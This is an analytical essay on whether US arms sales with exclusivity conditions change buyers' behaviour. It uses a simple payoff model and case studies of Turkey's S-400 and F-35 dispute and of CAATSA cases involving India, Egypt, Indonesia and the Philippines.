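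This result leaves out the conflict score, which the Cato Institute removed because one country can distort it. Kuwait's conflict score fell from 100 to 1 when it stopped taking part in the Yemen war. With conflict included, the average score of the 25 largest buyers fell by three points over the same period. The index's compilers had also switched to a new source of terrorism data that lowered many countries' scores, which they tried to correct for. They acknowledge that some buyers might have become even riskier without American weapons. The scores also don't measure whether buyers did what Washington asked. For example, a partner could cancel a Russian order because Washington insisted, while its courts grew more corrupt.

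### Counting successes

*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examines 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change a recipient's behaviour, and codes each as a success or a failure. It uses a logit model to estimate how each of sixteen possible factors, including features of the attempt, the recipient, the supplier and the international system, changes the odds of success.

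Sislin counted eighty attempts as successes, or 42 per cent. The Cato Institute study argues that thirty of these were really purchases, in which the United States traded arms for military bases (twenty cases), raw materials (five) or a promise to buy more American weapons (five). Without those thirty, the success rate falls to 50 out of 161, or 31 per cent. That objection is a little harsh, since a state that gives up a Russian radar to get an American jet is also making a trade. The more serious limit is that Sislin considered only the immediate result, so a condition that lapsed two years later could still count as a success.

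According to *Arms as Influence*, US attempts to influence arms recipients succeeded more often when the United States offered promises or rewards, sought a change in foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government, or supplied more of the recipient's arms. They also succeeded more often during the first half of the Cold War. An exclusivity condition attached to a new sale offers a reward for a change in foreign policy, so those two factors favor success. But a hedging state limits the share of its weapons that comes from the United States, and the United States is no longer as dominant as it was in the 1950s.

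Newer studies mostly examine military aid, and their results are worse for Washington. In *Bang for the Buck?*, Tessman and Sullivan studied events between the United States and aid recipients from 1990 to 2004. With limited exceptions, more American military aid led to less cooperation, and recipients that cooperated tended to receive less aid afterwards. This pattern could partly reflect Washington spending most on its most difficult partners, but that cannot easily explain the whole result because the study used statistical models designed to separate cause from effect. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) starts from the same negative correlation but argues that the aid only appears to fail, and offers a new explanation that treats counterterrorism aid as insurance.

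A government that pays for its own fighters may behave differently from one that receives them free. It can more easily buy elsewhere, but Washington also has less reason to keep supplying it regardless of what it does. *Military Statecraft* (Krause 1991) lists bargaining, structural and hegemonic power as the three kinds of influence that arms suppliers seek. A supplier that gets no specific concession may still gain broader influence, which counts of individual bargains would miss.

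### A model of a conditional sale

A simple model with three decisions connects these findings. First, the partner decides whether to accept the weapon with its condition. After delivery, it decides whether to keep complying. If it stops, the United States decides whether to cut it off. The numbers below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

Suppose a hedging state wants American fighters. Over their lifetime they are worth 10 to it after it has paid for them, with 6 coming from the aircraft as delivered and 4 from later parts, munitions and upgrades. Its best alternative, another country's fighter, is worth 6. Washington will sell only if the state drops its plan to buy Russian air-defence missiles, which would be a loss of 3 to the state. The state accepts because the American fighters are worth 4 more than the alternative, which outweighs that loss.

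Once the aircraft arrive, Washington can no longer take back the 6 the state gained from delivery. It can withhold only the parts, munitions and upgrades, worth 4. That is still more than the 3 the state would gain by buying the missiles, so the state keeps complying if it is certain that buying them would get it cut off.

Suppose the Russian missiles would do 5 units of harm to the United States by exposing the aircraft's secrets and encouraging other buyers to acquire them too. Cutting the state off would do 4 units of harm to the United States through lost sales, lost access to bases, and the risk of pushing the state towards Moscow. Washington would therefore enforce the condition, and because the state knows this, the condition holds.

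Reverse leverage changes this last calculation. If the state hosts American troops, or persuades Washington that a cut-off would frighten other partners, Washington's loss from enforcement may rise from 4 to 6. That is more than the 5 of harm the missiles would do, so Washington would tolerate them and the state would buy them. Delay can have the same effect, because a cut-off cannot undo harm already done. If the Russian radar has already gathered data that accounts for 2 of the 5, a cut-off can prevent only 3 of harm, and Washington would still lose 4 by imposing it.

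In practice the partner has to guess whether the supplier will cut it off. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, it expects to lose 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, by breaching. That is less than the 3 it gains, so it breaches. It will comply only if it puts the chance above 75 per cent. The table shows what each choice is worth to the partner in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Buy American and comply | Buy American and breach | Buy elsewhere | What the state does |
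|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 90% likely | 7 | 6.4 | 6 | Complies |
| Cut-off 60% likely | 7 | 7.6 | 6 | Breaches |
| Cut-off 60% likely; condition costs 5 instead of 3 | 5 | 7.6 | 6 | Signs, then breaches |
| Cut-off 90% likely; rival's fighter worth 8 | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | Buys elsewhere |
| Cut-off 90% likely; state makes half its own parts and munitions | 7 | 8.2 | 6 | Breaches |
| Cut-off 60% likely; half the aircraft still undelivered | 7 | 5.8 | 6 | Complies |

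When complying with the condition would lower the buyer's payoff by 5, a buyer that intended to comply would refuse the sale, because it would do better buying elsewhere. A buyer that signs does so because it expects to get away with a breach. The supplier should therefore worry when a partner quickly agrees to a very demanding condition.

Holding back half the aircraft adds 3 to what Washington can withhold, which is enough to make a state that doubts the threat comply. This leverage lasts only until the last aircraft arrives. It would last longer over a buyer that needs new deliveries every few years, as a buyer of AI chips may.

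So far the model assumes that a partner that complies will keep getting its parts. The University of Chicago dissertation *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026) argues that whether a client responds to a cut-off by giving in, bargaining, enduring the shortage or diversifying depends on whether it has another source and whether it believes the supplier is genuinely invested in its security. Suppose the state in the example thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will cut it off over an unrelated dispute even if it complies. Complying is then worth 7 − (0.3 × 4), or 5.8, which is less than the 6.4 it can expect from buying the jets and breaching, even if it believes a breach has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a cut-off.

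## Turkey, the S-400 and the F-35

Turkey is the fullest public test of an exclusivity condition. American officials told Turkey, a NATO ally, that it could have the F-35 stealth fighter or Russia's S-400 air-defence missiles, but not both. Turkey took the missiles, so the United States withheld the fighters, and Congress wrote the refusal into law. On 30 November 2026, more than seven years after the first missile parts arrived, Turkey's defence minister said that his country was ready to give up the S-400, but it still had the system as of 4 December.

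### From the Patriot to the S-400

Few people in Washington disputed that Turkey had good reason to want better air defence. Even a 2019 U.S. House resolution critical of Turkey acknowledged that it saw growing threats from aircraft and ballistic missiles. Turkey asked for the American Patriot system, but the two governments could not agree on price or on how much technology Turkish industry would receive. In 2013 Turkey chose a Chinese system instead, then dropped it two years later after its allies objected. In 2017 it signed for four battalions of the S-400, a decision that Hürriyet Daily News links to the failed Patriot request in *S-400 transfer option resurfaces as Ankara seeks US sanctions relief*.

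American accounts of the Patriot talks conflict. In July 2019 Trump expressed sympathy for Turkey and blamed the Obama administration for refusing to sell it the Patriot until Turkey had completed its purchase from Russia (Mehta and Gould, 2019, *Lawmakers say Trump is locked into Turkey sanctions*). That cannot be quite right, because Obama left office six months before Turkey announced the S-400 agreement. A day after Trump's remarks, his own press secretary wrote in *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) that the administration had repeatedly offered to move Turkey to the front of the queue for the Patriot.

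Turkey announced the agreement with Russia in July 2017, and Trump signed CAATSA on 2 August, so the sanctions threat came after President Recep Tayyip Erdogan had publicly committed himself. To comply, he would have had to back out of a deal with Vladimir Putin under visible American pressure.

Turkey formally received its first F-35s in June 2018. The jets became Turkish property but stayed in the United States for pilot training and were not due in Turkey until 2020, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Turkey, Fighter Jets, and the NDAA*. That gave Congress time to intervene, and the defence act that Trump signed in August 2018 stopped the jets from leaving until the Pentagon had reported on relations with Turkey, including the effect of the S-400 purchase.

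Defence Secretary Jim Mattis had asked Congress not to interfere. In a letter of 7 July 2018, he warned that dropping Turkey's parts makers could delay 50 to 75 jets by 18 to 24 months, FlightGlobal reported. He also assured lawmakers that the administration was pressing Turkey over the S-400 and Andrew Brunson, an American pastor in Turkish custody. A Turkish official who read the letter could reasonably have concluded that the Pentagon would find expelling Turkey too disruptive.

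By May 2019 the Pentagon had halted shipments of F-35 support equipment and Turkey had sent personnel to Russia for S-400 training, according to Janes (2019). Yet most American officials working on the issue believed almost until the last moment that Erdogan would choose the Patriot, according to *U.S.-Turkey Relations* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July, and five days later the White House ended Turkey's part in the F-35 programme.

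### Why one country could not operate both

A stealth aircraft is hard to detect because its shape and coatings reflect very little of a radar's energy back to it. The amount depends on the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, and the United States guards those figures closely. Turkey's F-35s would have flown within range of Turkish S-400 radars for decades. The radar crews could have used ordinary flight records to match each jet's position with the faint traces on their screens, gradually building a record of how an F-35 appears on a Russian radar. If that record had reached Moscow, for instance through the technicians who service the system, Russia could have used it to improve its own batteries.

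The White House wrote in 2019 that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform". This was a forecast, because Turkey never flew an F-35 at home and nobody could observe whether intelligence would leak. Russia can also point its own S-400s at F-35s that fly near its forces, although it would see them less often and without knowing their flight plans. The danger is greatest when the missile radars are switched on near F-35 bases, and much smaller when they are in a warehouse. Turkey's batteries are in storage, according to a Bloomberg report that Today.Az relays in *Kremlin* (2026).

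### What the break cost

Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s and had ordered 30 of them by August 2018. All 100 would have cost about $10 billion, based on the Bipartisan Policy Center's 2018 figure of $100 million per aircraft. Sources differ on how much Turkey had already paid. The War Zone's *No Stealth For You!* put its investment at $1.2 billion in 2018, Erdogan's figure is $1.4 billion, and DefenseMirror's *Six F 35 Jets Meant for Turkey to be Handed over* gave $1.5 billion. Turkey demanded a refund.

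Turkish manufacturers stood to lose much more. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters on the day of the removal that they made more than 900 parts for the F-35 and would lose over $9 billion in projected work during the life of the programme. She said moving that work would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. The United States also risked the delays Mattis had forecast, and it lost a sale of Patriot missiles to Turkey, which bought the Russian S-400 instead.

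Washington easily found a use for the jets. Janes reported that the Pentagon diverted eight aircraft intended for Turkey to the US Air Force in July 2020. Congress then let the Air Force take over six more that the manufacturer had finished but never delivered. Manufacturers have built more than 1,200 F-35s, and 19 countries have placed orders, according to ABC News in *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). Once the parts work had moved, Washington could keep Turkey out at little further expense. That is unusual, because a cut-off generally hurts the supplier too.

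In December 2019 Congress passed section 1245, the ban on transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. Air Recognition reported that Congress also funded storage for up to six Turkish jets, along with their simulators and helmet displays. CAATSA required the president to punish significant purchases, but the sanctions came in December 2020, 17 months after the first missile delivery. They targeted the Presidency of Defence Industries, Turkey's arms-buying agency. Brody lists bans on American export licences to the agency and on loans to it above $10 million, as well as asset freezes and visa restrictions on senior officials, including its head, İsmail Demir.

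The sanctions did not make it easier for Erdogan to back down. He called them a "blatant attack", and parties that held a large majority in Turkey's parliament jointly opposed them, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2021 he was still planning to buy a second batch of S-400s, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *US Congress Threatens to Block F-16 Deal with Turkey*. The sanctions did hurt Turkey, though. A Turkish official reportedly said in 2025 that they had obstructed the purchase of about $20 billion in spare parts for the country's existing F-16s. The official represents a party to the dispute, and the figure looks large, but a government that wanted to appear unharmed would be unlikely to have volunteered it.

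### Aircraft from elsewhere

Turkey then asked for new F-16s, an older American fighter that the 2019 law did not cover. Lawmakers threatened to block them over the S-400, but Washington wanted Turkey's vote to admit Sweden to NATO. Sweden had applied after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and every member had to agree. In January 2024, days after Turkey's parliament approved Swedish membership, the State Department cleared the $23 billion package, including 40 new F-16s and kits to upgrade 79 older ones, even though Turkey had kept its Russian missiles. Brody describes the aircraft as what Turkey extracted in return for its vote, which is a fair description of reverse leverage.

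Administrations of both parties have proposed major arms sales to Turkey while the sanctions on its procurement agency were in force, so Brody also overstates the sanctions' effect in arguing that they effectively bar such sales. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress of a possible sale of about 80 General Electric F110 engines, apparently overriding an informal objection from a committee leader. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers think the sanctions do not apply to this sale because the agency would probably not be a direct party. Nine members of the House have sponsored a resolution against it.

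Those engines are for the Kaan, a fighter that Turkey began to develop faster when it expected to lose access to the F-35. Britain's BAE Systems was already assisting the project, and Turkey hopes to have operational aircraft by 2028 or 2029. The Kaan has some stealth features, but it cannot yet fly without American engines, so Turkey has partly replaced its dependence on American aircraft with dependence on American components. In October 2025 Turkey also signed a deal of about £8 billion with Britain for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, and it is reportedly considering an American or European missile-defence system to replace the S-400. Despite its disputes with Washington, Turkey has not bought a Russian or Chinese fighter.

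### The promises of 2026

Several other disputes eased first. In January 2026 Washington ended its partnership with the Kurdish-led forces in Syria, which Turkey regards as an arm of a terrorist group. In March the Justice Department reportedly agreed to end a criminal case against Halkbank, a state-controlled Turkish bank accused of helping Iran evade sanctions. In April the American ambassador, Tom Barrack, said that readmitting Turkey to the F-35 programme was "fine" from Trump's point of view (Daily Sabah, *US envoy expects S-400-related Türkiye sanctions to be resolved 'soon'*, 2026).

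Trump went further on 7 July, when he visited Ankara for a NATO summit. "We're going to be taking the sanctions off," he told reporters, and he said he would consider selling Turkey the F-35 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Asked about the S-400, he said he had no concerns "about anything having to do with Turkey". But the Congressional Research Service notes that the State Department reportedly told members of Congress that same month that Turkey had "not yet met" the legal conditions for the aircraft. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, eighteen members opposed Turkey's readmission and wrote that no public evidence showed it had removed the missiles or taken them out of service.

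The most likely solution was to send the missiles to a third country, but Turkey needs Russia's permission because Russia attaches a non-transfer condition to the weapons it sells. Moscow can therefore obstruct Turkey's compliance with Washington's removal condition. Turkey's foreign minister reportedly raised the matter with Putin in June. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that nobody had yet requested such a transfer and that none could happen without Moscow's consent, though he did not rule one out. By 30 September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that the relevant contacts were under way, according to *Кремль* (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета.

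Turkish media have named the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as possible destinations for Turkey's S-400s, and Brody suggests India, which already operates the system. Any destination has to suit Russia, Turkey and the United States. Moving the system to a Gulf state that buys American arms could recreate the problem there.

On 30 November Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, met his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, at the Pentagon. TGRT Haber reported in *Türkiye'den S-400 hamlesi! Bakan Güler kesin kararı açıkladı* (2026) that Güler told journalists afterwards that Turkey was ready to give up the S-400 and that the decision was firm. He expected Washington to lift the sanctions and settle the F-35 question. He also asked for the original 100 aircraft on the original terms, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*, although Turkey had sought 40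 in the summer.

The next day Trump told reporters that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of the 400" and would get its F-35s. Hegseth was more careful, saying the president could decide on the aircraft once the missiles had gone to another country. On 3 December Turkish defence officials said only that contacts on the sanctions, the F-35 and the F-16 "will continue" and that national interests guided every step, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Defense officials*. They did not repeat Güler's offer in those remarks. Turkey may have been protecting its bargaining position, or may not want to announce a transfer before Russia approves it.

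Turkish media had suggested that Turkey might soon collect six F-35s parked at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which Güler had visited. According to a 4 December report by Skai.gr, *Πεντάγωνο* (2026), a Greek journalist asked the Pentagon about this, and a spokesperson referred him to a statement by an anonymous official. The official said that the visit did not change the American position and that nothing would happen on the F-35 until Turkey met the American requirements.

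### Did the condition hold?

The United States originally demanded that Turkey not buy the S-400. Turkey bought it anyway, although it had a real alternative in the Patriot and knew by the summer of 2019 that it could lose the F-35. Washington enforced the condition and kept the F-35's secrets away from the Russian radar, but the condition did not stop the purchase, and American officials did not get the Turkey with Patriots and F-35s that they wanted.

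Those who think the policy eventually worked would judge it by whether Turkey gives up the missiles. Turkey planned to buy a second batch in 2021 and is now asking Russia to let it part with the first. This change is hard to explain without the F-35 ban, which gives Turkey a reason to give the missiles up. But so far Turkey has only promised to do so, and the concession is much smaller than it would have been in 2019. The missiles are reportedly in storage, and when Iranian missiles threatened Turkey during the 2026 war, the United States and NATO worked to strengthen its air defences. Turkey would gain a hundred stealth fighters in return for a system it does not use, which is a good bargain for Turkey.

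Trump's friendship with Erdogan is another possible explanation, since the Biden administration kept Erdogan at a distance and the talks sped up after Trump returned. Yet Trump also liked Erdogan in 2019, and sympathised with him over the Patriot in the same week that the White House expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme. The friendship did not prevent the expulsion, and by December 2026 it had not got Turkey any jets. It probably had the narrower effect of making the reward more believable. A partner has little reason to make concessions for a reward it does not expect to receive, and under Biden Turkey could well have surrendered its missiles and still been refused. The law, meanwhile, kept Turkey from getting the reward without giving something up. If the missiles do leave Turkey, both Trump and the law will deserve some of the credit.

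### Why the law outlasted the president's wishes

Congress usually has to override a veto to stop an arms sale. Section 1245 reversed that burden by making the F-35 sale to Turkey illegal unless officials can certify specific facts or Congress changes the law. Opponents can therefore block the sale by doing nothing. They come from both parties, and Israel and Greece have encouraged them.

Trump could not easily have stopped the provision in 2019, because it was part of the annual defence act and he would have had to veto the whole act. The act also barred military cooperation with Russia and imposed sanctions on two Russian gas pipelines (Proto Thema, 2019). The 2018 restriction had been much weaker, since a Pentagon report was enough to satisfy it.

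Many laws let a president set aside a restriction by declaring that national security requires it, but Section 1245 requires the secretaries of state and defence to certify jointly that the missiles are gone, along with the associated personnel and equipment. A president can usually find a reason why a sale serves national security, but it is much harder to certify that four battalions of missiles have gone when they are still in Turkey. Trump dismissed the S-400 issue in July, but by December he was citing it as the obstacle. Holland and Pamuk reported him saying, "So we just can't do it."

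CAATSA gives Trump more room, so it is odd that the sanctions were still in place five months after he promised to lift them. He can waive them on national security grounds after Congress has had 30 days to review the decision, or 60 in late summer. In 2019 opponents tried to stop him from lifting CAATSA sanctions on companies tied to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. They won the House vote 362 to 53 but got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed to proceed in the Senate, and the measure would have faced a veto even if it had passed. He could also use the newer waiver, which avoids the review, but he would have to certify that Turkey's purchase does not significantly increase the risk to American weapons systems. His own White House wrote the opposite in 2019. Lifting the sanctions would also use up a concession without allowing Turkey to get the F-35, since the separate ban would remain.

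The ban still depends on the honesty of the certifying officials, who work for the president. Vice President JD Vance disclosed in the summer that the Pentagon was studying how to sell Turkey the jets even though it has the S-400, while acknowledging that American law required certain things to happen first. The two secretaries could certify while the missiles are still in Turkey if they read "possesses" generously. Congress would then have to block the sale itself, which would again require two-thirds of both chambers.

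## Uneven enforcement: India, Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines

Section 231 of CAATSA applied to the Russian arms contracts that India, Egypt and Indonesia signed in 2018 and the Philippines signed in 2021, as it did to Turkey's. India took delivery, and the United States did not sanction it. Egypt and Indonesia never received their fighters, and the Philippines cancelled its helicopter order after paying a deposit.

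### India

India signed a $5.43 billion contract for five S-400 units in October 2018. Congress had passed the looser waiver two months earlier with India in mind. But Randall Schriver, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, warned that he could not guarantee a waiver for future purchases. In response to American objections, Indian ministers said that India chose its weapons according to its own security needs.

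India received its first S-400 missiles from Russia in December 2021. Three units arrived before the war in Ukraine delayed the other two, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Air Defence Gets Stronger As Fourth S-400 Squadron Arrives From Russia*. The fourth arrived in May or June 2026, and the last could arrive early in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026).

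The United States has never sanctioned India for the purchase or formally granted it a waiver. In July 2022 the House passed an amendment in favour of a waiver, but it did not become law, and successive administrations have left the question open.

The United States kept supplying India with technology in the meantime. In August 2018 the Commerce Department moved India into a group of countries that can receive many sensitive goods without an individual licence. In October 2024 India agreed to buy 31 American drones for about $3.5 billion. In February 2025 Trump said he was clearing the way to provide India with the F-35, which Turkey had lost access to because it bought the same Russian missile. The two governments signed a new defence framework that year, and in November the State Department approved a $93 million sale of Javelin anti-tank missiles and guided artillery shells, according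 to the Center for International Policy's *Arms Without Leverage*.

India is seeking more Russian weapons. In August 2026, Russia responded to an Indian tender for five more S-400 squadrons, Senjo (2026) reported in *Russia responds to India's S-400 tender for 5 more squadrons*. The cabinet's security committee will decide once the two sides settle the price and the finance ministry agrees, according to Hindustan Times' *India moves to buy 5 more S-400s after Op Sindoor success* (2026). During Op Sindoor, India's fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, an S-400 reportedly shot down a Pakistani surveillance aircraft from 300 kilometres away. India and Russia are also discussing technology transfer for the Su-57, Russia's stealth fighter, Kumar (2026) wrote in *India-Russia talks on Su-57 fighter jet technology transfer*.

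Russia's share of Indian arms imports has still fallen, from roughly 70 per cent in the early 2010s to around 40 per cent. The Center for International Policy attributes the fall to India's own wish not to depend on any one supplier. Late Russian deliveries probably lowered the share too, so American pressure probably doesn't explain much of the decline.

The condition failed the four-question test. India never accepted it or complied with it, so there was no compliance to sustain. Washington neither enforced its law nor used the waiver that Congress had provided.

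### Egypt

Egypt ordered 24 Su-35 fighters from Russia in 2018 for about $2 billion, partly out of frustration with Washington. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Trump verbally promised Egypt 20 F-35s that year, but nothing came of it because the Pentagon objected and Israel was rumoured to have objected too. When Egypt bought Rafale fighters from France, American and Israeli pressure led France to supply them with a missile with a range of 80 kilometres instead of 100.

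In April 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Senate committee that Egypt's purchase of Russian Su-35 fighter jets would require sanctions. He said that Egypt had given "assurances" and understood the consequences, according to Al Defaiya's *US Warns Egypt of Sanctions if it Buys Su-35 Fighter Jets* (2019). Those assurances can't have meant much, because the deal was still alive seven months later, when Pompeo and Defence Secretary Mark Esper wrote to the Egyptian defence minister that major Russian deals would at the least complicate future American sales and assistance. US military aid to Egypt was $1.3 billion a year, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Warns Egypt Over $2Bln Russian Fighter Jet Deal* (2019) notes, so two years of aid were worth more than the whole order. R. Clarke Cooper, a State Department official, repeated the warning to journalists, saying that Egypt risked both sanctions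 and the "loss of future acquisition", the Associated Press (2019) reported.

Russia built Egypt's Su-35s anyway, but Egypt never took them. In 2022, the commander of Iran's air force said that American pressure had stopped their delivery and that Iran would buy the 24 jets left over from Egypt's order (Defense Mirror's *Iran just finalized a deal for Russian Su-35 fighter jets*). Iran announced a deal in March 2023, but two years later satellite images showed a Su-35 at an Algerian air base, in the paint scheme that Russia had used on the Egyptian jets. At least four more at the Russian factory carried Algerian markings, according to The War Zone's *Su-35s Once Expected To Arm Iran Are Now In Algeria* (2025).

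Egypt bought more Rafales instead, and Washington offered it F-15s as a reward. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told senators in March 2022 that the United States would provide the jets after "a long, hard slog", Military Africa reported. Three years later, The War Zone still described the F-15s as a "teased offer".

The condition held in Egypt without Washington having to impose a sanction, and the evidence for this is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. Pompeo's testimony is the only sign that Cairo accepted the condition in words, but Egypt had a signed contract and finished aircraft, and it left them in Russia. Algeria's purchase makes it much harder for Egypt to reverse that decision, at least for those airframes.

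How far the United States succeeded depends on its purpose. It kept Russian technicians and radars away from an air force that it helps to equip, but Russia has recovered some of the lost money because Algeria has bought at least some of the jets. For a while, the most likely result of Egypt's restraint was that Iran would get a modern fighter force.

Egypt may also have looked to China. Chatham House's *Egypt's purchase of a Chinese fighter jet* (2024) treated an Egyptian order for the J-10C as settled and as a sign that Cairo had become more willing to take risks since 2019. The order now looks doubtful, because in October 2026 Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that published *Indonesia reportedly expects Chinese J-10 fighter jets within six months* (2026), called Uzbekistan the second confirmed foreign customer for the export version, after Pakistan.

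### Indonesia

Indonesia first announced in 2015 that it would replace its old American F-5s with 16 Su-35s. The February 2018 contract covered 11 aircraft for $1.14 billion, and Indonesia was to pay half in palm oil, rubber, coffee and other commodities. It expected the first jets that October, according to Alert 5's *Indonesia revives abandoned Su-35 deal, adds Chinese J-10s*, a post on a specialist aviation blog, but none arrived.

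The deal stalled for almost four years. On 22 December 2021 the air force chief, Fadjar Prasetyo, said that Indonesia had abandoned it "with a heavy heart". BenarNews' *Indonesia Scraps Deal to Buy Russian Sukhois; Will Acquire US, French Warplanes* gives his reasons as the drawn-out process and the fear of US sanctions. Janes reports that he cited the budget, and adds that Indonesia and Russia had also quarrelled over the barter terms. In June 2023 the defence ministry more directly blamed the threat of CAATSA sanctions and of being put on the US Treasury's blacklist. Its statement appears in Air Recognition's *Indonesian Air Force to get 12 used Dassault Mirage 2000-5 fighters*.

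The ministry had a reason to blame Washington in 2023, because it was defending an unpopular plan to buy second-hand Mirage jets for €733 million. But other evidence supports its account. Janes' *Russia rebuts claims that Indonesia has dropped Su-35 fighter procurement plans* (2020) quoted an official who described American pressure over the Russian fighters and over about $200 million of Chinese patrol vessels. The Jakarta Post's *What's behind Indonesia's choice of F-15, Rafale and its implications* (2022) reported that Indonesian officials had also looked into a CAATSA waiver, which they would probably not have done if money were the only obstacle.

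Western replacements were expensive and slow to arrive. Indonesia signed for 42 Rafales in February 2022, but only six were under a firm contract at first, Giovanzanti (2022) reported. The first three arrived in January 2026. Washington also cleared a possible sale of F-15EX fighters worth up to $13.9 billion in February 2022, but talks stalled over the price. Indonesia also dropped its plan to buy Mirages.

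China offered Indonesia a quicker option. In October 2025 Defence Minister Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin announced that Chinese J-10s would be "flying over Jakarta soon", then said two weeks later that nothing was final. *The Garuda Meets the Vigorous Dragon*, from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, put the plan at 42 used jets for $9 billion and described them as a stopgap until newer fighters arrive. A J-10 costs $30 million to $40 million, according to the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2025), so 42 of them should cost at most $1.7 billion, and the $9 billion must cover much more than the jets.

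When a reporter asked in October 2026 when the J-10s would arrive, Indonesia's current air force chief said, "Just wait." Republika expected them within six months (*Asked When the J-10 Will Arrive?*, 2026). Jakarta has still published no contract, and reports of the number of jets vary between 24 and 42, as the Taiwanese journalist 李 (2026) noted in *中國殲-10首度進軍印尼？*.

Indonesia never publicly promised Washington anything, but it has gone without the Su-35 for eight years, and its defence ministry blames the threat of sanctions. The US condition has held so far, though arguments over barter and money leave some doubt about how realistic the purchase was. The Russian ambassador would not concede in 2021 that the deal was dead, and Moscow still said in 2025 that it had not been cancelled.

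The J-10s fall outside section 231, which covers only Russian arms, but they suggest that the condition left Indonesia's need to replace its F-5s unmet. The Su-35 was meant to fill that gap, the defence ministry's 2023 statement gave the same gap as the reason for the Mirage plan, and the J-10 is the latest candidate to fill it. Indonesia has spread its orders since the early 2000s because American sanctions in the 1990s had grounded many of its jets for want of spare parts, according to Fulcrum's *Why Did Indonesia Decide to Buy China's J-10 Fighter Jet?*, so it would be too simple to say that the United States drove Indonesia to China.

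### The Philippines

The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States, but President Rodrigo Duterte spent much of his term courting Moscow and Beijing. In November 2021 his government signed a contract to buy 16 Russian Mi-17 transport helicopters for 12.7 billion pesos, about $230 million, and it made a first payment in January 2022. Even after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Defence Secretary Delfin Lorenzana said the purchase would go ahead.

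The Philippines had abandoned its purchase of Russian helicopters by the end of Duterte's term in June 2022. Lorenzana told reporters the following month that he had decided to cancel because the country could face American sanctions, and that Duterte had approved. Filipino officials also worried that Washington might slow the bank transfers through which Filipinos working abroad send money home, although section 231 does not mention that penalty. The Russian ambassador replied that Moscow had received no formal notice and that one helicopter was ready to ship. In October 2022 the United States offered $100 million in military financing, partly to make up for the cancelled helicopters.

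The condition also held in the Philippines. The responsible minister publicly accepted the reason for it, the country gave up a signed contract and a deposit, and the deal has shown no sign of revival. But the war in Ukraine had made any Russian contract riskier, because Western sanctions complicated payment and Russia needed its own equipment. The threat might not have worked on the same government a year earlier. Manila had also ordered a substitute in February 2022, when it signed for 32 Black Hawk helicopters from an American-owned factory in Poland.

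### What separated the outcomes

| Buyer | What Washington risked by punishing it | Russian order when the buyer decided | American support at stake | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | A partner against China and a growing customer | Signed, with first delivery three years away | Patrol and transport aircraft; most combat equipment was Russian | Few for long-range air defence |
| Egypt | Cooperation with the largest army in the Arab world | Signed, with jets in production | $1.3 billion in aid a year | France |
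| Indonesia | Goodwill of a large non-aligned state | Signed, but stuck on barter and budget | Its F-16 fleet | France, the United States |
| Philippines | Access to a treaty ally facing China | Deposit paid, one helicopter ready | Alliance, aid and much of its equipment | American-owned factory in Poland |

India's importance to Washington is the usual explanation for why it escaped sanctions, but it is incomplete. Turkey was also important, yet it lost the F-35 and its procurement agency lost access to American licences. The Russian S-400 put more American secrets at risk in Turkey, which was about to base F-35s within the missile's range, than in India, which had no F-35s. Washington also wanted India as a counterweight to China, and could hope that India would move away from Russian weapons on its own.

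India and Turkey took delivery of Russian arms, while Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines did not. This split explains less than it seems to, because taking delivery is itself the breach. Washington sanctioned China's military procurement department in September 2018 and Turkey's in December 2020, both after the Russian equipment had arrived, and it punished no one for merely signing a contract. A buyer could therefore leave a signed contract unfulfilled for years, as Indonesia did, and see whether the threat of sanctions faded.

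Algeria is the cleanest comparison for judging how much Egypt's reliance on American support mattered, because it took aircraft from the batch that Egypt had left behind. Its combat fleet is overwhelmingly Russian, with 63 Su-30s and 40 MiG-29s, according to The War Zone, so Washington had far less to withhold from it than from Egypt. The comparison isn't perfect, since Algeria took its jets six years after Pompeo's warning to Egypt and may have judged by then that nobody was enforcing the law.

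India is more like Algeria than Egypt. It had American patrol and transport aircraft, but most of its fighters, tanks and submarines depended on Russian parts. Breaking with Moscow over the S-400 could have put that equipment at risk. The American condition was therefore far more burdensome for India than for the Philippines, which could drop 16 helicopters without endangering anything else.

Many countries sell fighters and transport helicopters, and the three states that backed out found French or American substitutes. Fewer countries make long-range air-defence missiles. India could in principle have bought the American Patriot, but Turkey's experience suggests that a buyer may find its price and terms hard to accept. Five or six cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, particularly as the factors tend to occur together. For example, states that rely on American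 equipment also tend to be able to fit Western replacements easily.

### The argument over exempting India

The case for not sanctioning India was that sanctions would have harmed the United States more than the missiles did. Blocked export licences would have hurt American arms companies and the Indian forces that Washington was trying to strengthen. Mukesh Aghi, who heads a business group that promotes trade between the two countries, argued that sanctions would damage relations for decades and push India towards Russia. Aghi was not neutral, but Mattis had reached a similar conclusion at the Pentagon. India and Russia had also agreed on the S-400 in principle in 2016, before the law existed, and the second waiver made an exemption consistent with the law's design.

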